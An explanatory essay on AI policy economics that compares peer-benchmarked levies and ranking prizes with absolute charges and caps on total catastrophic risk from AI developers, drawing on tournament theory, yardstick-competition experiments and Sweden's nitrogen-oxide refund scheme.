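# Rewarding the safer AI developer versus limiting total AI risk

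## What is a relative levy, and how does it differ from a limit on risk?

A relative levy is a charge or reward whose size depends on how a firm compares with its competitors. Applied to advanced AI, it would take money from developers whose systems are riskier than their rivals' and pay it to developers whose systems are safer. Risk here means the risk of catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a biological weapon. A limit on risk instead sets a level of danger that one developer, or all of them together, may not exceed, regardless of how developers compare with one another.

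Both policies start from the idea of an external cost, which is harm that an activity does to others and that whoever causes it does not pay for. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou used factory smoke as an example and argued that a tax could correct the problem. A charge meant to make a firm count its external cost is called a corrective levy, or Pigouvian tax. Ideally, its rate equals the extra harm from one more unit of the activity. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among AI's external costs, because private firms collect the gains from frontier development while society and future generations bear the danger. They add that any figure for the probability or the damage is speculative, which makes the rate hard to set.

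A developer's risk also falls on its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through a period of very fast progress, in which a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all three have at stake. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%. A lab that speeds up raises the hazard for all three but considers only its own expected loss. So each lab has a reason to go faster than the three would choose together, even without counting the harm to the public.

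### Fees that pay for rebates

A government can encourage safer AI by fining careless developers or subsidizing careful ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares the two in a model of AI suppliers and their customers. Fines raise safety investment without public money but reduce the profits from adopting AI, while subsidies raise both investment and profits but need funding. A feebate combines the two by charging developers whose risk is above a benchmark level and using the money for rebates to those below it.

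The relative levy is modeled on pollution fees that are returned to the industry that paid them. *Refunding Emissions Payments* (Hagem, Hoel and colleagues, 2015) studies these fees, which are typically easier to accept than an ordinary tax. In one version, each firm's refund is proportional to its output, so a firm with 30% of the industry's output and 40% of its emissions pays 40% of the fees and gets 30% of them back. The benchmark is the industry's average emissions per unit of output, which changes as firms pollute more or less per unit.

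A feebate is a relative levy when its benchmark is the performance of the other developers. The benchmark can instead be a fixed public standard or the firm's own record from the year before.

An assessor may have little idea whether an AI developer's annual risk is 0.2% or 2% and still be fairly confident that it is higher than a rival's. An error that adds the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the differences between them, so it would distort a charge on the level of risk but not a relative levy. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) identifies another problem with charging for the level of risk: Pigouvian taxes fail to achieve the best outcome when developers hold differing beliefs about risk and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. A relative levy would still need honest estimates, though they could be rougher.

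### Adding up the risk of several developers

What the public cares about is total risk, the probability that at least one developer's systems cause a catastrophe in a given period. Write p₁ for the risk from developer 1, p₂ for developer 2, and so on up to developer n. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe is the product of the separate chances of safety, and total risk is whatever remains:

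total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

From here on, the example uses three imaginary developers, A, B and C. Their annual risks are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real company. In year one the risks are 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. The chance of getting through the year safely is therefore 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.994, or about 98.8%, so the total risk is about 1.2%. When risks are this small, the total is almost the same as their sum. The example has two alternative versions of year two.

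| Annual risk | Year one | Year two, if every risk doubles | Year two, if every risk rises by 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| C | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Total | about 1.2% | about 2.4% | about 2.4% |

Both versions of year two are equally bad for the public, but they affect the gaps between developers differently. Doubling widens the gap between A and C from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, while the equal rise leaves it at 0.4. A remains the safest and C the riskiest in both versions, so a prize based only on rank would pay out as before even though total risk had doubled.

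The formula assumes that the developers' risks are independent, which is convenient but probably false. AI developers hire from the same pool of people, copy one another's methods and buy similar chips. Suppose that 0.1 percentage points of each developer's year-one risk comes from a single shared flaw that would cause a catastrophe at all three at once. The formula counts that flaw three times. Counting it once, and treating the rest as independent, lowers total risk to about 1.0%. Total risk could be as low as C's 0.6%, if every catastrophe at A or B coincided with one at C, or as high as the sum of all three risks, 1.2%, if no two catastrophes coincided.

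If each developer's individual risk stays the same, shared causes of failure make it less likely that at least one developer fails. That may not reassure a regulator much, because a flaw that spreads from one developer to the others also raises their individual risks, and three failures at once could do more damage than one.

### Five instruments

The table lists five policies that are easy to confuse. In it, t is a rate of charge, L is a limit for one developer, and R is a limit for all developers combined.

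| Instrument | Rule | Developers A, B and C in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking prize | Fixed payments according to the order of risk | C pays, A receives, B does neither |
| Levy against the peer average | Each developer pays t × (own risk − average risk); a negative result is a rebate | The average is 0.4%, so C pays on 0.2 points, A receives on 0.2 points and B is at the benchmark |
| Absolute charge | Each developer pays t × own risk | A, B and C pay on 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points |
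| Per-developer threshold | No developer's risk may exceed L | With L at 0.6%, all three may go ahead |
| Cap on the total | Total risk may not exceed R | With R at 1.2%, the three fit, with almost nothing to spare |

The ranking prize and the levy against the peer average are both relative levies, but only the second depends on how far a developer's risk is from the average. Under the ranking prize, C gains nothing by cutting its risk from 0.6% to 0.41%, but a further cut to 0.39% moves it out of last place. Under the levy against the average, each cut of even a hundredth of a percentage point lowers C's levy.

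The size of the reward also depends on which average is used as the benchmark. If the average includes the developer's own risk, a developer that cuts its risk by 0.3 points also lowers the benchmark by 0.1, so it receives only two thirds of the reward implied by the stated rate. Using the average of the other two developers avoids this. With either average, the fees and rebates sum to zero.

Under an absolute charge, a developer pays for each unit of its own risk, whatever its peers do, and gets no refund tied to performance. Suppose a catastrophe would cost outsiders $1 trillion, another invented number. Each 0.1 point of annual risk then has an expected cost to outsiders of $1 billion, so a correct charge would be $6 billion for C and $2 billion for A. If every developer's risk doubled, all the charges would double.

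**An absolute charge puts a price on risk but doesn't cap it.** Developers still decide how much risk to add. If C expects a faster training program to add 0.4 points of risk and $10 billion of profit, C will pay the extra $4 billion and go ahead. Faivre and Cen list this among the general objections to corrective taxes, but they also see it as a strength, since banning an activity outright may be too strong a response. They consider the objection especially serious when no payment can undo the harm, and give unsafe AI development as one example.

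An economist could argue that C's program is worth its risk, and that a cap blocking it would be a mistake, if $1 trillion is the right figure for the damage and the $10 billion reflects real benefits to customers. But any damage figure for the worst outcomes, including human extinction, is little more than a guess. And if the $10 billion is mostly business taken from A and B, society gets little in exchange for the danger. A regulator could raise the rate until C held back, but would have to raise it again whenever the profits from getting ahead grew.

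A per-developer threshold does limit the amount of risk, but for each developer separately. Gan describes a version from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. In the group's worked example, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40% over the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan uses both figures as inputs to an illustrative scenario, so they aren't evidence of what such a rule would achieve.

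A threshold also doesn't limit the number of developers, so total risk can grow even when every developer complies. If each developer poses a 0.6% risk, the total is about 1.8% with three developers and about 5.8% with ten.

A cap on the total closes that gap. The government fixes a total and divides it among the developers by allotment, auction or trade, so a fourth developer could join A, B and C only if one of them gave up part of its share. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies this kind of scheme to AI, but its purpose is to make computing more efficient and sustainable. Regulators cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe the way they can meter electricity and computation.

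### Proposals for AI so far

No AI levy with a peer benchmark appears to have become law, or even appeared in a published bill, by December 2026. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, October 2026) lists taxes that American governments have enacted, proposed or could adopt, ranging from taxes on data-center electricity and imported chips to taxes on layoffs and windfall profits. None of the 34 entries mentions catastrophic risk or a developer's standing among its peers.

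The bills of that autumn had other purposes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, that would fund housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. Senator Mark Kelly's proposal would draw on technology profits to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Under either proposal, a developer could not reduce what it owed by making its systems less likely to cause a catastrophe.

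The nearest proposals are in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), by Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama. The article combines four measures: rewards for safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI, escalating tax penalties for non-compliance, and the transfer of penalty money to public safety research. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki describes the conditions in a review of the article. Developers would earn research credits for verifiable spending, for instance on testing systems against attack or making their decisions easier to interpret. Buyers would earn credits for products that meet standards such as those of NIST, the US standards agency. Developers would face surcharges for preventable risks and could lose past tax benefits after a serious safety failure.

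This plan partly resembles a feebate, because it moves money from unsafe developers toward safety. But the penalties fund independent research, not the safer competitor. Developers are judged by their spending and by fixed standards, so all three could qualify for a credit in the same year, or none could. In a later article, *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that tax incentives can "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable." That is a large part of the plan's political appeal, but it also means that developers could keep building more dangerous systems at full speed while claiming the credit.

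Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, puts more emphasis on rewards. In addition to tax credits, Arbel suggests preference in government purchasing for firms that show "safety leadership," a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year, and a public leaderboard of who solves recognized safety problems first. The medal and the leaderboard come closest to a ranking prize, since a place taken by one laboratory is unavailable to others. But because they reward research achievements, a developer could win a medal in the same year that the risk it poses doubled.

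Arbel supports prestige rewards partly by citing a US workplace-safety program whose participants have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Firms have to meet the program's standards to take part, so some of that difference may reflect which firms get in. He also argues more broadly that such rewards are cheap, politically feasible and compatible with stricter rules later. These limited claims seem right, and they don't depend on the rewards holding total risk down.

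Other proposals use different benchmarks. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for security and safety research, open to a developer that spends more than it did the year before. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on safety tests, judged against a public standard. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make firms share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, so a firm's payments would depend on its peers' failures, whether or not it is safer than they are.

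An online comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI progress by taxing training data, comes closer to a peer benchmark. The commenter argues that a model's harm to society depends mainly on its size relative to the state of the art, because a pioneer advances the field in a way that a hundred laggards do not. A charge based on this would depend on rivals' models, but it would measure who is ahead rather than who is more dangerous.

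In theory, the safer developer may not always be the right one to subsidize. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a model of competing developers who differ in how seriously they take the chance of disaster. In this model, subsidizing the safety-conscious developer is typically better when its competitor sees almost no risk. When the competitor is only moderately less concerned, it is sometimes better to subsidize the competitor.

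## What does a relative levy reward when every developer's risk rises?

A levy against the peer average charges each developer t × (own risk − mean risk), with t here in dollars per percentage point of annual risk. The payments sum to zero because the developers' differences from the mean sum to zero.

Suppose t is $10 billion per percentage point, which is 1% of the hypothetical catastrophe's $1 trillion cost. In year one the mean risk is 0.4%, so A, at 0.2%, receives $2 billion, and C, at 0.6%, pays $2 billion. The table compares year one with the two versions of year two, both of which have double the total risk.

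| | Year one | Every risk rises by 0.4 points | Every risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | receives $2 billion | receives $2 billion | receives $4 billion |
| B | neither pays nor receives | neither pays nor receives | neither pays nor receives |
| C | pays $2 billion | pays $2 billion | pays $4 billion |
| Industry's net payment under the levy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry's payment under an absolute charge at the same rate | $12 billion | $24 billion | $24 billion |

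In the last column, A has doubled its risk and its rebate has doubled too. If all three developers instead halved their risks, A's rebate would fall to $1 billion, so the safest developer would lose money when the industry became safer.

### The incentive that remains

The levy still gives each developer a reason to be careful, because each controls only its own risk and its payment rises with that risk. If the benchmark is the mean risk of all n developers, a developer pays t(1 − 1/n) for one more point of risk, or about $6.7 billion with three developers and t set at $10 billion. If the benchmark is the mean of the other developers, it pays the full $10 billion, the same as under an absolute charge at that rate.

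Suppose each of the three developers could start a training program that adds 0.4 points of risk and $3 billion of profit. If the levy compares each developer with the mean of the other two, starting the program adds $4 billion to its levy, so nobody starts it. If the mean includes all three, the program adds only about $2.7 billion, so all three go ahead. Their increases then cancel out in the levy calculation, and each keeps the whole $3 billion. A regulator could fix this by raising the rate by half, to $15 billion per point, which makes the two versions identical.

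Laboratory evidence suggests that a levy of this kind can change behavior. *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods* describes experiments on a rule that taxes people who contribute less than the group's mean to a shared good and subsidizes those who contribute more. The taxes exactly fund the subsidies, however much people contribute. An earlier version of the study, *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* by Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter, reports "immediate and large efficiency gains" in many different settings. But the subjects in such experiments share the benefits of what they contribute, so they have little reason to conspire against the rule. AI developers may have more reason to do so, because they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

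The refund removes the average burden, which is the total bill rather than the price of one more unit of risk. Some decisions depend on the total bill. Suppose B earns $3 billion a year before any charge, while its 0.4% risk has an expected cost to outsiders of $4 billion. An absolute charge would put B out of business, and total risk would fall from about 1.2% to about 0.8%. B stays in business under the relative levy because the levy costs it nothing.

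The levy can even pay a developer to enter. A fourth developer, D, with a risk of 0.39% would be slightly safer than the average of the other three, so it would receive $100 million a year even though its entry would raise total risk to about 1.6%. Under an absolute charge, D would need to expect at least $3.9 billion in profit to justify entering.

The levy rewards a developer that slows down alone, because it saves the full rate on each unit of risk it avoids. If all three slow down together, their total bill stays the same, whereas under an absolute charge it would fall. The levy also leaves developers with more money for the next training run than an absolute charge would. If the assessor scored risk per system or per unit of computing, even a developer that slowed down alone might get no reward.

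### A prize for rank alone

A ranking prize gives developers weaker incentives to cut risk than the levy against the average. Suppose C pays A $2 billion because C has the highest risk and A the lowest. A can let its risk rise from 0.2% to 0.39%, just under B's, and keep the whole prize, even though total risk rises to about 1.4%. If getting out of last place would cost C more than $2 billion, the prize gives C no reason to cut its risk.

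This example assumes that everyone knows the risks exactly, and the standard theory of such prizes assumes that they don't. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, study two workers who compete for a winner's and a loser's salary. Each worker's output is the sum of their effort and luck. More effort improves the chance of winning, and each worker keeps adding effort until

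cost of a little more effort = (winner's salary − loser's salary) × g(0)

where g(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be so nearly equal that a little extra effort decides the contest. If the workers don't mind financial risk, an employer can choose the gap between the salaries so that they work exactly as hard as they would if paid the full value of their output. So a prize for rank can, in principle, do as well as a payment for each unit.

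This result depends on chance errors in the assessment. If an assessor can measure risk to within 0.01 points, A can let its risk rise almost to B's level without losing the comparison. If the estimates are often wrong by 0.2 points, A needs to keep its risk further below B's, because the smaller the gap, the more likely A is to lose. A moderately inaccurate assessment could therefore give A a better incentive to limit its risk than a precise one.

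Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, show that such contests fail when luck plays little part in the outcome. A small prize is then enough to motivate both contestants, but it's so small that one of them would do better to stop trying and accept the loser's reward, which is the same however far behind they finish. They add that a sure loser ruins everyone else's incentives, since the others no longer have to work to stay ahead.

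Their remedies would help with some of the problems in the AI example. One is to require a winning margin. If A had to beat B by 0.1 points, its risk could rise only to just under 0.3%. Another is a handicap for the weaker contestant, as in golf. With many contestants, they find that a penalty for last place works better than a prize for first, because each contestant has only a small chance of winning the prize, while one that stops trying is likely to come last. But all these rules still compare each developer with the others, so if B's risk rises, A's can rise too.

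### What a comparison filters out

The best-known scheme for regulating firms by comparison is yardstick competition, which Shleifer (1985) proposed for monopolies in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*. A water company that is the only supplier in its region, for example, has little reason to cut costs if the regulator lets it charge whatever its service costs. Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2003) explain in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* that a fixed price solves this problem, but the regulator has to know what an efficient company's costs would be. Shleifer's solution is to base each company's price on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. A company that cuts its costs keeps the savings, and in equilibrium every company cuts them to the efficient level.

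This is encouraging for a relative levy because it means that comparison alone can lower the level of something, not just rank firms. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, list applications of yardstick competition to American hospital payments, Norwegian buses, Japanese railways and British water companies. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, report that yardsticks improved efficiency or lowered prices in several cases and did less well in others.

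But Shleifer's companies are much easier to compare than AI developers. They are identical, or differ in ways that the regulator can observe and correct for, and they don't take one another's customers. AI developers differ in size and in how capable their systems are. A small laboratory with weak systems might have a risk of 0.05%. Compared with A, B and C, it would collect $3.5 billion a year without doing any safety work.

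Comparing each developer with others of similar capability, or adjusting the benchmark for capability, would stop the levy from paying small laboratories for being small. But a developer that builds a more powerful and more dangerous system would then get a more generous benchmark, so its growth in capability would be partly exempt. I don't see how a purely relative scheme can avoid both problems.

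The main argument for comparison is that it is often easier than measuring output directly. Lazear and Rosen point out that ranking people takes less information than measuring each person's output, so contests make sense where rank is easier to observe. Companies can count what salespeople sell and often pay them by the unit, while executives, whose output is harder to measure, compete for promotion.

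Lazear and Rosen also work out when a contest is less noisy than a payment for measured output. Suppose each estimate of a worker's output contains an individual error with variance σ² and a shared error with variance s², which might come from one supervisor judging everybody too harshly. A payment for measured output then has a noise variance of σ² + s². In a contest between two workers, the shared error cancels and the variances of the two individual errors add up to 2σ². The contest is therefore less noisy whenever the shared error has the larger variance.

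That could easily be true of AI. Assessors of all three developers might rely on the same guess about how often a stolen model would lead to a biological attack. If the shared error is typically 0.5 percentage points and the individual errors are typically 0.1, an estimate of one developer's risk is typically off by about 0.51 points, but the estimated gap between two developers is typically off by only about 0.14.

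Errors that multiply every estimate by the same factor don't cancel. If the assessor overstates every developer's risk threefold, the ranking stays correct, but A's rebate rises from $2 billion to $6 billion.

Real changes in circumstances cancel out just as errors do. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, give the example of salespeople whose results depend partly on regional conditions that head office can't observe. A regional slump lowers everyone's sales by the same amount, so it changes neither their ranking nor how hard they work for a prize. The best contest outperforms the best set of individual contracts when such common shocks are large enough, but does worse when there are none, because it then only adds the noise in other people's results.

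In this model nobody causes the slump, so the employer is right to ignore it. A common rise in AI risk can also have an outside cause, such as a published discovery that makes every company's models easier to steal. But it can also happen because all the developers shorten their safety testing or build more dangerous systems. **Subtracting the mean removes both kinds of rise**, and the public needs protection from both. The subtraction lets a regulator set payments without knowing the absolute level of risk, but it also leaves those payments unchanged when every developer's risk rises by the same amount.

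Nalebuff and Stiglitz count this kind of adjustment as an advantage, and for many purposes it is. A teacher who grades on a curve can use the same system for easy and hard tests. In their model, contestants also work harder for the same prizes when a new technology makes effort more productive. By the same logic, if AI systems become harder to understand, so that an hour of safety work achieves less, developers competing for a fixed prize will do less of it. They might also do less under an absolute charge, but they would pay for the added risk.

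### Agreeing not to compete

Because the payments sum to zero, developers as a group gain nothing from the levy by becoming safer. Suppose each of three developers could cut its risk by 0.1 points for $600 million. A developer that does this alone saves $1 billion on the levy, which compares its risk with the mean of the others, so all three do it. Their payments then return to where they started, and together they have spent $1.8 billion. The public has avoided $3 billion of expected harm, but the developers would have been better off agreeing not to make the cuts.

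Shleifer called "susceptibility to collusive manipulation" an important limitation of yardstick competition. Potters and colleagues tested this weakness with 29 pairs of students at Tilburg University. Each student managed a monopoly for 50 rounds and chose its cost level, from 0 to 25. High costs benefited the manager, who didn't have to work at keeping them down. The efficient cost level was 4, but the two managers together earned the most at 20.

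In 16 pairs, each firm's maximum price was the other firm's cost, which corresponds to a levy that compares each developer with the mean of the others. In the other 13 pairs, the maximum price was the average of both firms' costs. In theory, if the firms competed, the first rule would achieve 100% of the possible benefit to society and the second 91%. In the experiment, the first rule achieved 76%, barely above the 73% that full collusion would give, while the second achieved 88%. Pairs colluded perfectly in an average of 27 of the 50 rounds under the first rule, compared with 11 under the second.

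The likely reason is that the stricter rule left managers with more to gain from colluding. Under the first rule, a manager earned 144 points a round by competing and 400 by colluding. Under the average rule, a manager already earned 353 by competing. The students didn't need a formal agreement to collude. Under the first rule, a player with the lower cost raised it in the next round 58% of the time.

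In the first part of their experiment, Dijkstra and colleagues had 132 students play in pairs for at least 20 rounds and let them talk through a chat screen. One firm in each pair had twice as many customers as the other. The colluding price was 12.

| Benchmark for the price | Predicted price if firms compete | Average price observed | Rounds with full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, weighted by firm size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43% |
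| Average cost, unweighted | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71% |
| The other firm's cost | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56% |
| The lowest cost | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92% |

The lowest-cost benchmark did worst, even though its AI equivalent, measuring every developer against the safest one, sounds demanding. The leader has no incentive to cut costs, since any cut lowers the benchmark by the same amount. The other firm then has no reason to undercut the leader, and both can settle at a high cost without colluding.

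In the second part, with 423 students and groups of two or three firms, full collusion occurred in 53% of rounds whether the benchmark was the other firms' costs or the weighted average. Prices were slightly lower with the others' costs (9.71 against 10.32), but the difference was only weakly significant. The two experiments therefore gave different results on which benchmark is better, though collusion was common under both benchmarks in each.

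The participants were students playing for small sums, with no competition authority to fine them. They also saw each other's costs after every round, while an AI developer can only guess at a rival's true risk, so an agreement between developers would be harder to enforce. But competition for customers, which tempts members of an ordinary cartel to break their agreement, would often push AI developers to neglect safety, just as their agreement required.

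Chong and Huet suggest a way to make collusion harder. In their model, two firms know whether conditions in their industry are good or bad, and both want the regulator to believe conditions are bad. If their reports conflict, the regulator can work out who is lying and reward the honest firm. An AI regulator could similarly pay a developer that revealed a danger its rivals had denied. But Chong and Huet warn that the reward needed may be unrealistically high.

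### Holding rivals back and taking gambles

A developer can also improve its relative position by making its rivals look worse, which gives it a reason to withhold safety techniques from them. Suppose A discovers a technique that would cut B's and C's risks by 0.1 points each. Sharing it would reduce expected harm to the public by $2 billion, but it would also lower the others' mean risk by 0.1 points and cost A $1 billion of its rebate. Under an absolute charge, sharing wouldn't change A's payment. A still has some reason to share, since a catastrophe at B would hurt A too, but the relative levy discourages it.

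Nalebuff and Stiglitz note that contests give no incentive to cooperate and can reward destructive acts that hurt a rival more than the contestant who commits them. In a laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), *Sabotage in Tournaments*, widening the gap between the winner's and loser's pay increased both effort and sabotage. Calling the destructive activity "sabotage" reduced it. For AI, raising the levy's rate might therefore lead to more safety work but also more secrecy about it.

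Evidence from real companies is less direct. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, studied firms that pay their chief executives partly for outperforming peers. Such executives may cut prices or overspend on advertising because doing so hurts competitors even more than their own firm. Members of illegal cartels have agreed not to fight in this way, so relative pay should be safer for them. Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other firms to use relative pay, and more than twice as likely in concentrated industries. Firms were about five times as likely as usual to drop it in the year the authorities broke up their cartel.

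Other explanations are possible, since firms that join cartels may differ in many ways. But no such pattern appeared when the benchmark was a broad stock index, which no single firm can push down. A levy on the few frontier AI developers would instead use a benchmark that each developer could noticeably affect.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether comparing firms encourages research. Lefouili (2015), in *Does competition spur innovation?*, finds that stronger yardstick competition increases the incentive to invest in cost-saving innovations, while Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, shows that it may discourage investment needed for efficient operation.

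Finally, Nalebuff and Stiglitz argue on theoretical grounds that competing for a prize can lead people to set aside their natural caution and choose riskier methods. They regard this as a benefit in research and development, where a gamble may bring a discovery forward and a failed attempt usually does little harm. However, a failed gamble with a dangerous AI system could do great harm.

Suppose C, in last place with a risk of 0.6%, can replace its safeguards with an untested design that is equally likely to lower its risk to 0.3% or raise it to 1.1%. Its expected risk would rise to 0.7%. Under a ranking prize, C should take the gamble, because it would move ahead of B if the design worked and stay in last place if it didn't. Under the levy against the mean of the others, the same gamble would raise C's expected payment from $3 billion to $4 billion, so C would have a reason to keep its current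 safeguards.

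## What happened to total pollution when firms were charged against their peers?

Sweden has run a levy with a peer benchmark since 1992. Power stations, heating plants and factories pay for the nitrogen oxides from their boilers, gases that acidify lakes and harm people's health. The money goes back to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce. The scheme compares plants by their pollution per unit of energy, because comparing their total emissions would mostly reward small plants for being small. But the harm depends on the total:

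total pollution = pollution per unit of output × output

Suppose an industry produces 100 units and emits 1 kilogram of a pollutant for each. If its firms cut that rate by 20% and raise output by 30%, they emit 0.8 × 130 = 104 kilograms. The total rises by 4% even though every firm may have become cleaner per unit. With 30% more output, the rate has to fall by about 23% to keep the total at 100 kilograms, and if output doubles, the rate has to halve.

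### Why a refund encourages output

The largest boiler at the Åby plant in Örebro produced about 910,000 megawatt-hours in 2005 and emitted about 56 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, according to annual results from Naturvårdsverket, Sweden's environmental protection agency (*Miljöavgift på utsläpp av kväveoxider vid energiproduktion år 2005*, 2006). At 40 kronor per kilogram, the charge was about 2.3 million kronor. The refund that year was 8.68 kronor per megawatt-hour, or 7.9 million kronor, so the plant gained 5.6 million on that boiler.

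At the boiler's usual rate, one more megawatt-hour would have added about 2.5 kronor to its charge and 8.7 kronor to its refund. The scheme therefore paid it about 6 kronor to produce more, even though that meant emitting more. Under a tax with no refund, the same megawatt-hour would have cost it 2.5 kronor.

Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, derives the general rule. When firms get refunds according to their share of the industry's output, one more unit of output costs a firm

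charge × (own rate − average rate) × (1 − own market share)

whereas a plain tax costs it the charge × its own rate. A firm that is cleaner than average has a negative cost, so the scheme pays it to expand. A dirtier firm pays only for the gap between its rate and the average. This reduces pollution when a clean plant's extra output replaces a dirty plant's, but not when the extra output comes on top.

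A large market share also weakens the reward for becoming cleaner, just as counting a developer's own risk in the peer average does. A firm with half the market keeps only half of what it would otherwise save by cutting its emission rate, and a monopolist would have no reason to cut its rate. Sweden's charge covers 288 plants, most too small for this to matter much. Coria and Mohlin find in *On Refunding of Emission Taxes and Technology Diffusion* that refunds can speed up the spread of cleaner technology if firms don't try to influence the size of the refund. If they do, the spread could be faster or slower than under a plain tax.

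A firm can cut its emissions by installing cleaner equipment or by producing less. Hagem and colleagues show that an output-based refund preserves the reward for cleaner equipment but reduces the reward for producing less, so **the fee has to be higher than a plain tax to achieve the same cut in emissions**. The cut also costs society more, because firms buy expensive equipment when producing a little less would have been cheaper.

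In the model, some firms produce more than they would with no environmental policy. This can happen when emissions depend little on output, as in a blast furnace that has to stay hot however much metal it processes. Extra output then raises the firm's refund by more than it raises its charge.

Governments can also tie refunds to reductions in a firm's emissions rate, meaning its emissions per unit of output. Böhringer, Fischer and Rivers (2022), in *Intensity-based Rebating of Emissions Pricing Revenues*, compare several rebate designs at the same emissions price. A rebate proportional to output that also rewards a lower rate gives firms the strongest incentive to cut their rate. A rebate for the amount of pollution avoided gives them the strongest incentive to cut output. The ordinary output-based refund puts the least pressure on output and emissions.

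In *Refunded emission payments scheme*, Heimvik (2020) studies a refund for verified cuts in a firm's total emissions, based on a Norwegian fund. Because producing less counts as a cut, this refund can reach an emissions target at the lowest cost, unlike an output-based refund. But the regulator has to know how much each firm would have emitted without the policy. Heimvik assumes this amount is constant over time, which would be unrealistic for an AI developer whose systems change every few months.

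### Sweden's rate and total

The Swedish figures for both quantities come from the 2006 report and Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), which extends the series to 2024. A gigawatt-hour is 1,000 megawatt-hours.

| Year | Boilers and other units | Energy produced (gigawatt-hours) | Nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour (kg) | Total nitrogen oxides (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 181 | 37,465 | 0.409 | 15,305 |
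| 1995 | 210 | 46,627 | 0.268 | 12,517 |
| 1997 | 371 | 54,911 | 0.275 | 15,107 |
| 2010 | 475 | 85,476 | 0.191 | 16,337 |
| 2015 | 401 | 66,562 | 0.171 | 11,391 |
| 2024 | 415 | 65,217 | 0.176 | 11,453 |

In the first three years, emissions per unit of energy fell by 34%. Energy production rose by 24%, but total emissions still fell by 18%. Sweden extended the charge to smaller units in 1996 and 1997, so 1997 is a better baseline for later years. By 2010, emissions per unit of energy had fallen by another 31%, but energy production had grown by 56%, so total emissions were 8% higher than in 1997.

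Energy production was unusually high in 2010. By 2024 it was only 19% above its 1997 level, while the emission rate was 36% lower, so total emissions were down by 24%. The charge coincided with a large and lasting fall in the emission rate, but it did not limit output, which determined whether total emissions also fell.

These figures don't show how much of the growth in output came from the refund and how much from cold winters or rising demand. The charge was also not the only pressure on emissions, since each plant has a permit that limits them. But Naturvårdsverket reports that nitrogen oxides from industrial combustion have halved since 1990, while those from industrial processes, which are exempt from the charge, have fallen by only about 18%. The agency attributes the difference to the lack of a similar incentive for process emissions.

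That may be part of the explanation, but the two groups also differ in how easily they can reduce emissions. Most of the remaining process emissions come from recovery boilers, which pulp mills use to burn waste liquor and recover chemicals. The agency Naturvårdsverket notes in *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, its proposal to reform the charge, that add-on cleaning technology is less established for these boilers.

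The rate has barely changed since 2015. Sweden raised the charge from 40 to 50 kronor in 2008 and has kept it there, so inflation has eroded its value. In its reform proposal, the agency also blamed the refund, which it said weakens the incentive to cut emissions and subsidizes energy from combustion. After about three decades of running the scheme, the agency wanted to move it closer to a plain tax. It recommended refunding 60% of the money instead of all of it and ending the exemption for recovery boilers.

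The payments can also look odd to anyone concerned with total emissions. In 2024, power and heating plants emitted nearly half of the scheme's nitrogen oxides but received about 35 million kronor net, more than any other sector. Pulp and paper mills emitted less than half as much and paid 43 million. The scheme rewards low emission rates, and the power and heating plants had a lower rate.

### France's car feebate

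In January 2008, France introduced a tax of up to €2,600 on the most polluting new cars and a rebate of up to €1,000 on cleaner ones. The government set the emission classes itself, so the scheme was not strictly a relative levy. But like the Swedish charge, it rewarded a low emission rate, in this case carbon dioxide per kilometer, without limiting how many cars people bought or how far they drove.

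D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin (2011), in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*, used records of all new car registrations and a survey of people's journeys to estimate the effect on emissions. Buyers shifted strongly toward the classes with rebates, so the emissions rate improved. But the policy also increased car sales, and making and driving the extra cars produced enough emissions to outweigh the improvement. The published version also estimates that the policy was bad for the environment overall.

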